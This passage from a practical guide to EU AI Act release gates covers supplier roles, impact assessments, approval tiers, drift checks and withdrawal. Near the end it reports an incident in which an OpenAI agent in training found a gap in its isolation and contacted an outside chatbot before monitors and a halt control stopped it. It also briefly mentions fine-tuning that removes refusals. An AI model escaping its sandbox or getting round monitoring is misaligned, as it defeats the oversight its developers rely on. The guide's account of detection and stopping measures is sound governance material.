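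| The figures in the file are correct | Ten figures traced to reports on the same version | Company's choice |
| The instructions declare the results and limits | Final text compared with the test reports | Article 13 |
| The quality system works in practice | A procedure and a recent record for each of the 13 elements | Article 17; the records are the company's choice |
| The provider has chosen the right assessment | Written answers to the four steps, with the standards applied | Article 43 |
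| The assessment is complete | An internal report, or a valid certificate with its conditions met | Article 43, Annexes VI and VII; the internal report is the company's choice |
| The declaration is signed and identifies this system | The signed declaration, including the data protection statement where it applies | Article 47, Annex V |
| The marking, contact details and accessibility are in order | Screenshots and an accessibility test | Articles 16 and 48 |
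| The system is registered | The entry in the EU database or national register | Article 49; Annex III systems only |
| The records will last ten years | A named archive owner and a successful test retrieval | Article 18; the owner and the test are the company's choice |

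## Bought systems and models made by other companies

Most companies buy AI systems or build them on another firm's model. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system as sold is only a deployer, and the supplier has to produce the technical file and the declaration of conformity. But the bank can take on the supplier's duties by changing the system or its purpose, sometimes without noticing. Reviewers at the deployment gate therefore have to establish the company's role before they ask the supplier for evidence.

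Deployers' duties start on the same dates as the other high-risk rules, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. The rules on changes of role and on cooperation between companies are in the same section of the Act and also start on those dates. Model developers have had to document their models under Article 53 since August 2025.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

*Article 25*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

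| What the company does | It becomes the provider | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A staffing agency sells a bought CV tool to employers under the agency's brand | The agency resells the tool under the supplier's name |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A bank retrains a bought credit-scoring model on current-account transactions, which the supplier had not planned for | The bank moves the cut-off within a range that the supplier tested and allows |
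| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants | The employer uses the assistant to draft invitations to interview |

The new provider needs everything the original provider would have needed, including a quality management system and a conformity assessment. Few buyers can put these in place in the weeks before a launch, so the company should determine its role before it signs the contract.

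The rule on branding applies "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the duties differently, so the staffing agency can agree that the supplier will keep the technical file and carry out the assessment. It is less clear whether such a contract changes whom an authority can fine. The agency should assume that it remains answerable, and should secure a right to see the documents.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A buyer cannot apply this test without knowing what the provider planned, so it should ask for a list of permitted changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, reported in June that the AI Office was still writing the official guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.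 A sensible criterion is that the buyer logs every change it has made beside the passage in the supplier's documents that permits it. A change with no such passage blocks the release until someone has assessed it.

A change of purpose is the easiest to miss because it may involve no technical work. The employer in the table only wrote a prompt and connected a folder of CVs. It could argue that the supplier is the provider, because the supplier sold the assistant as suitable for anything and ranking applicants was therefore already an intended purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification give this argument some support, but the supplier will probably disagree. The employer would be using a high-risk system for which nobody had prepared a technical file.

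Article 25(3) has a separate rule for products under Section A of Annex I. A lift manufacturer that buys an AI safety component and sells it as part of its lift, under its own name, is the provider of that component. A company that builds a CV tool on another firm's language model is a provider because it has developed its own system, regardless of Article 25.

### What the original supplier owes the new provider

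When a company becomes the provider in one of these three ways, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new one and supply the information, technical access and other help needed to comply. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. According to the amending text from the European Parliament and Council, cooperation includes, where relevant:

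- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The bank that retrains its credit-scoring model could use this list to ask how the original model was tested and where it fails. It might not be able to demand a copy of the model, because Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and intellectual property. The supplier might offer a test environment instead.

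The cooperation duty does not apply if the original provider has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough, as long as the sales material does not contradict it.

Such a clause should block a high-risk release because the buyer would have all the duties of a provider but no legal right to the information needed to meet them. The buyer would probably also breach the contract, and the supplier could cut off access while the system was deciding who gets a loan. The contractual problem already exists, so the clause should block releases before December 2027 too.

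If the supplier's terms prohibit high-risk use, the buyer can get a signed exception, choose another product, or narrow the use until it is no longer high-risk. If the terms allow high-risk use on certain conditions, such as having a person review every refusal, the buyer can make those conditions gate criteria.

The exception is defensible where a supplier never designed its product for high-risk work, since it may have no relevant tests to share. But it also gives suppliers an easy way to leave the whole burden with their customers, who know less about the system. Competition may limit this, because a supplier that excludes every high-risk use loses the banks and employers that want its product for such uses.

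### Evidence to obtain from suppliers

The supplier must give the deployer instructions for use, but the technical file is for authorities and notified bodies. The deployer has to get any other information from the public database or through the contract.

| Supplier | Evidence | What the buyer checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Declaration of conformity, and any notified body's certificate | It names this system; the certificate's conditions allow the planned use | Articles 43 and 47; the EU database for most Annex III systems |
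| System | Instructions for use | The intended purpose covers the buyer's use, country and customers | Article 13 |
| System | Test reports | Version, sample, date, and results for each relevant group | Contract |
| System | Known failure modes | Each one has a control or cannot occur in this use | Article 13 for foreseeable risks; contract for the rest |
| Model | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Permitted uses, capabilities, limits, input formats, origin of the training data | Article 53 and Annex XII; binding now |
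| Model | Test results, failure modes and notice of new versions | The results concern the version that the system will call | Contract; Article 25(4) for high-risk systems |

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give system builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size, and type and source of training data. It does not list test results, so a company could receive everything Annex XII requires and still not know how often the model invents a qualification when it summarises a CV. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so documentation for an older model may be missing.

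Some suppliers of older high-risk systems will never have to produce a declaration. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the concession for systems already on the market depends on when the first unit of a type and model was lawfully released. If that was before the deadline, the supplier can keep selling units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. In 2029, a bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system that nobody has assessed under the Act.

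Article 111(2) grants this concession to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the bank may have no duties under Articles 26 and 27 for such a system. The contract should give the system's date of first release and state whether the supplier relies on the concession. The bank can require the same evidence in either case, since its borrowers would face the same risks as with a newer system.

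### How far to rely on a supplier's tests

A supplier's test results apply to a buyer only to the extent that the buyer's version, settings, data and people match those in the test. Suppose a supplier reports that its credit-scoring system wrongly rates 3% of creditworthy applicants as bad risks. In the test, 90% of these applicants were employees, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% were self-employed, with an error rate of 12%. At a bank where 40% of creditworthy applicants are self-employed, the system would wrongly rate 6% of all creditworthy applicants, even if the error rate for each group stayed the same.

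The bank can do this calculation only if the supplier gives results for each group, so it has good reason to require them in the contract. The bank should also run its own test. If the system wrongly rates 60 of 1,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans, the upper bound on the error rate is about 7.4% at 95% confidence. This test may still understate the error rate, because the bank has no repayment records for people it refused.

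A model supplier's scores, like public benchmarks, cannot replace a test of the finished product. A supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name. The company should lock the model version in its settings where the supplier allows this. Otherwise, the contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of model changes.

### Written agreements and open models

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts, so the supplier of a language model inside a CV tool clearly has to sign such an agreement.

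A useful agreement covers each item that the provider's technical file needs from the supplier, with a date and a contact. It should also cover notice of new versions, help with serious incidents, access for testing, and what happens to the documents if the supplier goes out of business or withdraws the product. Confidentiality needs its own clause because Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, under which suppliers will share most of the information.

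A large model developer may refuse to negotiate with a small company. The AI Office may publish free template terms for these contracts, but they would be voluntary. If the developer's standard terms and published documents already contain everything the technical file needs, the company can attach them to a short written agreement. If anything is missing, the company should choose another model, because it cannot lawfully complete its own file without that information.

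Free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. Article 53(2) exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from supplying documentation to system builders, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that downloads an open-weight model may therefore need a written agreement with a developer who has no duty to document the model and may not respond to its requests.

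A licence is a kind of written agreement, but most licences disclaim any duty to assist rather than specify what help the developer will give. A company can get the model from a host that will sign an agreement and provide support, or it can keep a copy of the weights, licence and published documentation, test the model thoroughly, and record its attempts to contact the developer. The second approach may produce better evidence, because the company has full access to the model, but it leaves open whether the licence is a sufficient written agreement.

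### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a general-purpose model itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

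The European Commission still gave the one-third threshold in its FAQ in April 2026, and described cases that exceed it as exceptional. The threshold is guidance and is not in the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. A company near the threshold should check the current guidance.

Very few companies will come near the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens of bank correspondence takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

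If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, Freshfields gives the threshold as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The bank's fine-tuning would still be about 800 times too small. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification.

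Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A few hours of training can remove a model's refusals using a tiny fraction of the original compute, so staying below the threshold doesn't show that the modified model is safe. The threshold also doesn't determine who is the provider of the *system*. If the bank fine-tunes the model inside a bought credit-scoring system, it may have substantially modified that system under Article 25(1), however little compute it used. The gate record needs separate entries for the compute threshold, the model's safety and the system's provider.

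### The deployer's own gate

A company that remains a deployer still has duties under Article 26, which the Omnibus did not change. In the example below, a bank wants to use a bought credit-scoring system for consumer loans. It receives 40,000 applications a year, and loan officers will review the 10,000 or so that the system recommends refusing. The legal duties come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, but the bank chooses most of the evidence itself.

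| Criterion | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The planned use follows the instructions | The instructions compared with the bank's loans, countries and applicants | Blocking |
| Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Named officers, training records, a trial reversal and a staffing calculation | Blocking |
| Input data are relevant and sufficiently representative | A comparison of every data field, and a test on past applications | Blocking, or conditional if the bank can leave out the affected loans |
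| The bank can keep and read the logs | A test export and a retention period | Blocking |
| The people concerned will know about the system | The application form and any notice to staff | Blocking |
| Someone can suspend the system | A drill in which officers process applications by hand | Blocking |
| The bank has completed its fundamental rights impact assessment | The assessment and proof of notification | Blocking |

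Authority means that an officer can approve a loan the system recommends refusing. The bank can test this by having an officer reverse a trial refusal and checking that the approval reaches the payment system. If officers need a manager's signature only when they disagree with the system, they will soon stop disagreeing. Training alone is weak evidence of effective oversight, because biased advice strongly influenced professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

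Support for reviewers includes enough time to do the reviews. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, 10,000 reviews a year take 2,000 hours, which is more than one full-time job. A bank that sets aside 800 hours for them gives its officers less than five minutes per case, even if its procedures require a proper review.

The duty on input data applies to the extent that the deployer controls the data. A bank could make a simple mistake, such as sending monthly income after tax when the supplier's "income" field expects annual income before tax, and every applicant would look poorer than they are. The supplier's tests of the model would not catch this. Comparing each field's meaning, unit and source with the instructions takes a day or two and catches such mistakes.

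Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. If the system runs on the supplier's servers, the bank should get a contractual right to export the logs before it counts on having them. Six months may be too short to detect a pattern of unfair refusals.

An employer that introduces a high-risk system at the workplace must first inform the affected workers and their representatives. Separately, any deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system on them. This second rule covers borrowers and outside job applicants. Article 26 does not say when the second notice is due, but a bank can inform borrowers on the loan application form, before it scores them. The duty still applies if an officer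 reviews the decision, because the rule covers systems that only assist.

If the bank has reason to think that normal use of the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier first and then the authority. Financial firms fulfil the duty to monitor the system by complying with their sector's governance rules. That concession refers only to monitoring, so a bank should not assume it covers suspension and reporting.

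Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and may not use one that its provider should have registered in the EU database but did not. Police who search recorded images for a suspect's face generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decision the courts can review.

### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

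The fundamental rights impact assessment examines how a particular deployer's use of a system could harm people. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, three groups of deployers must carry one out before first use:

- public bodies
- private companies that provide public services
- companies that use AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

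The first two groups must carry out the assessment for all uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The third must do so only for the uses named. Our bank is in the third group for its credit-scoring system, but it does not have to assess a CV tool unless the bank also provides public services. The credit-scoring entry does not cover systems for detecting financial fraud. Systems that are high-risk only under Annex I do not require an assessment either.

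The assessment has six parts. The table shows each one completed for the bank, which has about 30,000 creditworthy applicants a year and the error rates given earlier.

| Required content | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The system scores each application; officers review every recommended refusal and make the decision |
| Period and frequency of use | From January 2028, for three years; about 40,000 applications a year |
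| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, especially the self-employed and recent immigrants with short credit histories; family members who depend on the loan |
| Specific risks of harm | The system wrongly recommends refusing 1,440 self-employed applicants and 360 employees a year |
| Human oversight | Officers check self-employed applicants' accounts before seeing the score, and have 12 minutes for each review |
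| What happens if harm occurs | A free complaint route, a new decision within ten days, and a named director who can suspend the system for self-employed applicants |

The bank can take much of the material for the fourth entry from the provider's instructions, but it has to apply that material to its own customers. Writing that "the system may be less accurate for some groups" would not be specific enough. The bank should also talk to a few self-employed applicants, who may point out harms that its staff would miss, such as losing a contract while a complaint is pending.

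Article 27 requires a deployer to assess the risks but doesn't limit how serious they can be. A bank could describe a serious risk of discrimination, notify the authority and begin lending without breaching this article, though it might well breach equality law. The bank therefore needs its own rule for what blocks a release, such as a maximum difference between groups in wrongful refusals, measured after officers have reviewed the cases.

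### Rating the risks to rights

*Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce its risks systematically. FRA called for clear and consistent guidance.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method from advice to EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. This suits credit scoring well. If the bank rated the risk of discrimination very high and the risks to privacy, consumer protection and access to a remedy low, an average would look acceptable while self-employed immigrants were still losing loans. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for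 the same researchers, states that it is not official EU guidance.

Deployers that want a complete procedure can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. It has five phases and a questionnaire. Its main audience is public authorities, so a bank would need to adapt it.

### The official template and notification

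After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed AI Office template. For a bank, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The Act does not require the authority's approval or set a period for it to object, so the gate criterion is proof that the bank has sent the notification. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed a system to be used before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

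The template is still a draft. The European Commission announced it on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with an explanatory notice on who must do the assessment and when. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an online version. The draft follows the six parts of Article 27, so a bank that organises its assessment the same way now should be able to transfer its answers later.

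A bank will usually have done some of the work for the fundamental rights impact assessment already. EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment for automated evaluations of people that lead to significant decisions, which includes most credit scoring. The original Article 27 required the fundamental rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. The Omnibus lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. The bank can often reuse the description of the process, the categories of applicants and the security measures, but it may need to add the comparison of wrongful refusals between groups.

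The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) can share a file. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines them in 64 pages. Each assessment should still reach its own conclusion, because a system can handle personal data lawfully and wrongly refuse people.

Data protection law also already affects how the bank designs its process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Such decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances and with safeguards. Officers who approve nearly every recommendation in seconds could therefore create a legal problem long before December 2027.

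National law may require more than Article 27 does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum standard for public bodies, which member states can raise, whereas providers' duties are the same throughout the EU. Others could object that a regulation meant to harmonise the market should not allow a different assessment in each member state, and the text of Article 27 does not settle the question. A public authority should check its national rules before treating the EU template as complete.

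The assessment applies to the first use, and in similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. The bank could reuse most of its work for a second consumer loan with the same kinds of applicant, but less of it for mortgages, which involve larger sums and different households. The bank must update the information when any of the six parts changes. If self-employed people rise from 40% to 60% of creditworthy applicants, the expected number of wrongful recommendations rises from 1,800 to 2,400 a year, even if the supplier has not changed the system.

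## Who approves a release, and when a system must be checked again

The AI Act requires a signature before a high-risk system is released but lets the provider choose who signs. Annex V requires the declaration of conformity to state the signatory's name and function, and Article 17 requires an accountability framework for managers and staff. Neither provision mentions a committee, a legal review or a veto, so a provider could let the product manager who wants the launch sign the declaration.

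Systems in the lower tiers need no signature. The signed declaration and the accountability framework become binding with the other high-risk rules. The other approval arrangements below are company policy.

### Dividing the responsibility for risk

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets this commitment and turns it into a checklist. The report concerns developers that manage systemic risk from their models, so a maker of recruitment software has no duty to follow it, though the roles also suit a smaller product.

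| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risk and answering for the result | Head of the recruitment product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owner assess the risk, and tracking whether the work gets done | Compliance team |
| Assurance | Checking independently that the process works | Internal auditor or outside tester |
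| Oversight | Setting the risk limits and supervising everyone else | The board, or a committee of it |

Support and assurance are easy to confuse because the compliance team may do both. A compliance officer who helped write the technical file is less likely to notice what it leaves out. In a company of 12 people, someone may have to hold two roles, but the owner should never also provide the assurance. A small company can hire an outside tester for a few days instead.

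The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A reviewer who cannot read the logs or rerun a test can check only that the documents exist.

### Approvers for each tier

The number of approvers should depend on how much harm a bad release could do. A spam filter does not need a committee.

| Tier | Who approves | Whose agreement the approver needs |
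|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody | A lawyer records why the release stopped |
| Minimal-risk | Product owner | Nobody, unless the data protection or security check finds a problem |
| Transparency | Product owner | Whoever tested the notices, marks or labels; for image, video and audio generators, also a lawyer and a security tester |
| Exempted | Product owner | A lawyer outside the project who has read the exemption assessment |
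| High-risk, as provider | A named senior executive | A committee of legal, security, data protection and an independent reviewer |
| High-risk, as deployer | Head of the department that will use the system | Legal, data protection, and the staff who will oversee the system |

The committee should advise the executive rather than vote. If six people vote, each can assume that somebody else read the bias report. Each member should be able to stop the release over a failure in their own subject. If the executive thinks the evidence is good enough and a member does not, the release is on hold until the board decides in writing.

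The independent reviewer should have no stake in the launch and should not have helped build the system. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes how outside organisations will examine the company's models, includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. An ordinary company could ask its reviewer to declare any financial interest and to stay out of the product team for a year after the review.

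### Reviews at more than one stage

A single check on launch day comes too late for some risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages for the company's most advanced models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

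Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour. OpenAI treats the move to internal use as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI runs more evaluations before public release, with outside testing for the most capable models.

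Under the AI Act, a provider that gives an unfinished CV tool to its own recruiters for real vacancies has normally released it, even if it is called a beta. The tool should therefore pass the full gate before it is used for a real vacancy, rather than just before the first sale.

OpenAI also separates advice from decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who can reject a recommendation are also responsible for the company's commercial success, which weakens the arrangement. A company that copies it could require its leaders to send the board their reasons for each rejection.

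Most companies need fewer stages than a developer whose models can break into other companies' computers. Two stages would probably be enough for the CV tool, one before the provider collects sensitive data or trains a model and one before first real use.

### Conditional releases and waivers

A criterion should be blocking if failing it would break a law in force, exceed a risk limit or leave the company unable to stop the system. Most others can be conditional. The company should classify each criterion before it sees any results, for the same reason that it sets test thresholds in advance.

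A waiver is signed permission to release a system that has failed a conditional criterion. It should state the failure, the limits on use, who will fix the problem, the end date and what happens on that date. Suppose trials show that recruiters recover five of the ten borderline applicants with career breaks, not the six assumed in the risk register. Five people a year, or 2.5%, would then lose their place, which is within the 3% limit. The executive could allow 60 days of use at one employer while the recruiters receive more training. If a repeat trial still falls short, the software stops ranking, and recruiters read every application.

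A waiver's end date has little force unless it is enforced automatically. A company that grants two waivers a month and closes each within three months has about six open at a time. If closing them takes a year, it has about 24, and people may forget why many of them were granted. The board should see the list of open waivers every month, and no waiver should be extended more than once.

No waiver can excuse a breach of the law. A chatbot without the required AI notice breaches Article 50 even if executives approve its release. Once the high-risk rules apply, waivers for high-risk systems can cover only criteria that the company added itself.

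### Approving one exact version

An approval should name the software version, model, prompt, cut-off, safeguards and instructions that the approver saw evidence for. Release software can enforce this with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Before installing each file, the software compares its hash with the one in the approval and blocks the file if they differ. Prompts and settings need hashes as much as code does, because a quick edit to a prompt can change who gets an interview.

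A company cannot calculate a hash for a model that runs on a supplier's servers, but it can record the supplier's version name and run a fixed set of CVs through the system every day. Outputs vary a little even when the model has not changed, so the company should first measure this normal variation and investigate only larger changes.

### Whether checks before release work

New York City has had a legal deployment gate for hiring software since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

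*Null Compliance* (2024) found published audits at 18 of 391 employers, or fewer than one in 20. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools do this, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit means a breach, a tool outside the law or no tool at all.

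A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City officials had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

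The EU Act partly avoids the problem of silent employers, because a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption will have to register its system. But a provider that decides its tool falls outside Annex III registers nothing. Systems can also go unreported inside a company if teams decide for themselves whether their software needs a gate. Comparing the system inventory with purchase records would reveal some of these omissions. In August 2026 state auditors also criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

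The New York findings are good evidence that a rule can be in force while few people follow it or properly check compliance. They are weaker evidence about a company's own gate, where the approver can refuse the release. They also do not show whether the audits reduced discrimination. No study appears to compare harm from AI systems released with and without such gates.

Surgical checklists are a better-studied comparison. In 2009, researchers reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a safety checklist. In a 2014 study of 101 hospitals, researchers found no significant fall in deaths after the Canadian province of Ontario required checklists. The studies also differed in other ways, so they do not prove that the requirement caused the different results. Still, reported use of a checklist is not enough to show a benefit.

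### The objection that gates become paperwork

Critics of release gates can make a strong case from this evidence. Teams learn which phrases get approval and copy them from the last release. An approver under pressure to launch signs a file that nobody has read. The company may then be worse off than with no gate, because its managers believe that someone checked the system.

One remedy for a gate that checks only whether documents exist is to shorten its list of criteria. A reviewer who has two hours for 60 criteria can spend two minutes on each, which is enough time to see that a bias report is there but not to read it. Demonstrations also help, because a live test in which a recruiter reverses a rejection is harder to fake than text copied from last year.

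A company can also test its gate by planting ten defects in practice files, such as a test report for the wrong version or an error rate with no sample size, and counting how many the approvers find. If they miss seven, the gate needs fixing before anyone relies on it. The independent reviewer can recheck a sample of real approvals, as the state auditors did in New York. Neither check tests whether the criteria themselves prevent harm. A company can learn that only by comparing its predictions with what happens after release.

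### Substantial modifications and planned changes

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider will sell the changed system or an existing customer will keep using it. A substantial modification is any unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 of the original Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

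It is safer to treat any unplanned change that could alter a test result as one that affects compliance. "Affects" doesn't specify a direction, so a provider could argue that a new model that only improves accuracy leaves compliance intact. But the accuracy figures in the instructions and the technical file would no longer describe the system, and accuracy could fall for one group even if it improves overall.

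Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. This rule covers only systems that keep learning, but the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any system.

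A plan needs limits that an assessor can check. For the CV tool, it could allow retraining every three months on the same data fields and a cut-off between 60 and 70, provided each version passes the original tests. A promise to "improve the model from time to time" would be too vague to assess. The provider should test both ends of the permitted cut-off range before release, because the original approval covers the whole range.

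### Supplier updates, drift and serious incidents

A supplier's new model version can be a substantial modification even if the provider changes none of its own code. The provider should stay on the old version while it runs the same applications through both. Suppose that, of 1,000 qualified applicants, 25 fall below the cut-off only with the new model and 15 only with the old one. The rejection rate rises by just one percentage point, but 40 people get a different result. A reviewer should look at who those people are before anyone approves the update.

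Drift is a gradual change in a system's performance caused by changes in the people or data around it. A tool that scores CVs could drift without any update if more applicants start using AI to write their CVs and the scores bunch together.

Small monthly checks can easily miss drift. Suppose the tool rejects 11% of qualified applicants at release, and the rate later rises to 15%. Every month, recruiters read a random sample of applications without seeing the scores and identify 200 qualified people. If the provider investigates whenever the tool has rejected 30 or more of them, it will have a false alarm about one month in 20 and will detect the real rise in any given month only about half the time. A quarterly check of 600 qualified people, with a threshold of 80 rejections, would detect the rise nearly nine times in ten with about as many false alarms per check, but detection could come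 three months late. If one applicant in five is qualified, finding 200 means reading about 1,000 applications, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. The provider should plan for this work before release.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A CV tool that unlawfully discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.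 Under the amending law of the European Parliament and Council, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead.

| Event | First response | When the full gate applies again |
|---|---|---|
| Change within the approved plan | Run the tests that the plan requires | If a result falls outside the planned range |
| Unplanned change to the model, data or purpose | Hold the change | Before it reaches any user |
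| Supplier's model update | Stay on the old version and compare the two | If the plan does not cover the update, or the results exceed its limits |
| Drift | Investigate, and have people review more cases | If the estimated harm exceeds a risk limit |
| Serious incident | Suspend use, preserve the evidence and report | Before the system restarts |

### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so it must exist before release. The Commission's forthcoming guidance will include a template, which the European Parliament and Council made voluntary so that providers can adapt monitoring to their organisation.

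The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, which lie outside the deferred sections of Chapter III. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so the reasoning for deferring conformity assessment should also apply to them. A company can adopt both now as policy.

A useful monitoring plan specifies the data to collect, the alarm levels, how often someone reviews them and who must act. Much of the data belongs to customers. For example, a provider can't check its own risk register if an employer never reports which candidates its recruiters moved forward against the system's recommendation. The gate criterion could be a successful test export from one customer, plus a contract that requires the others to supply the same data.

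### Stopping and withdrawing a system

If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate. The provider can do this only if it has set up the means in advance.

Stopping a problem can take much longer than detecting it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts where the models run, so it does not depend on an off switch in each researcher's program. For OpenAI's frontier research, output also stops if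 the control fails.

A recruitment firm can take longer than 35 seconds to stop its system, but it should time its own drill from the first alarm to the last automated decision. Holding rejection emails for 24 hours would give it time to catch a fault before applicants receive them. The approver should also check that recruiters can work without the tool and that the company has current contact details for every customer. Returning to the previous version is a good fallback only if that version's approval is still valid.

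Switching a system off does not reverse the decisions it has already influenced. At 20,000 applications a year, a fault that goes unnoticed for 15 days affects about 820 people. The provider needs logs that identify these people and a plan for reviewing their applications. It should also keep a copy of the faulty version, because Article 73 forbids making changes that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities.

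### Systems released before the deadline

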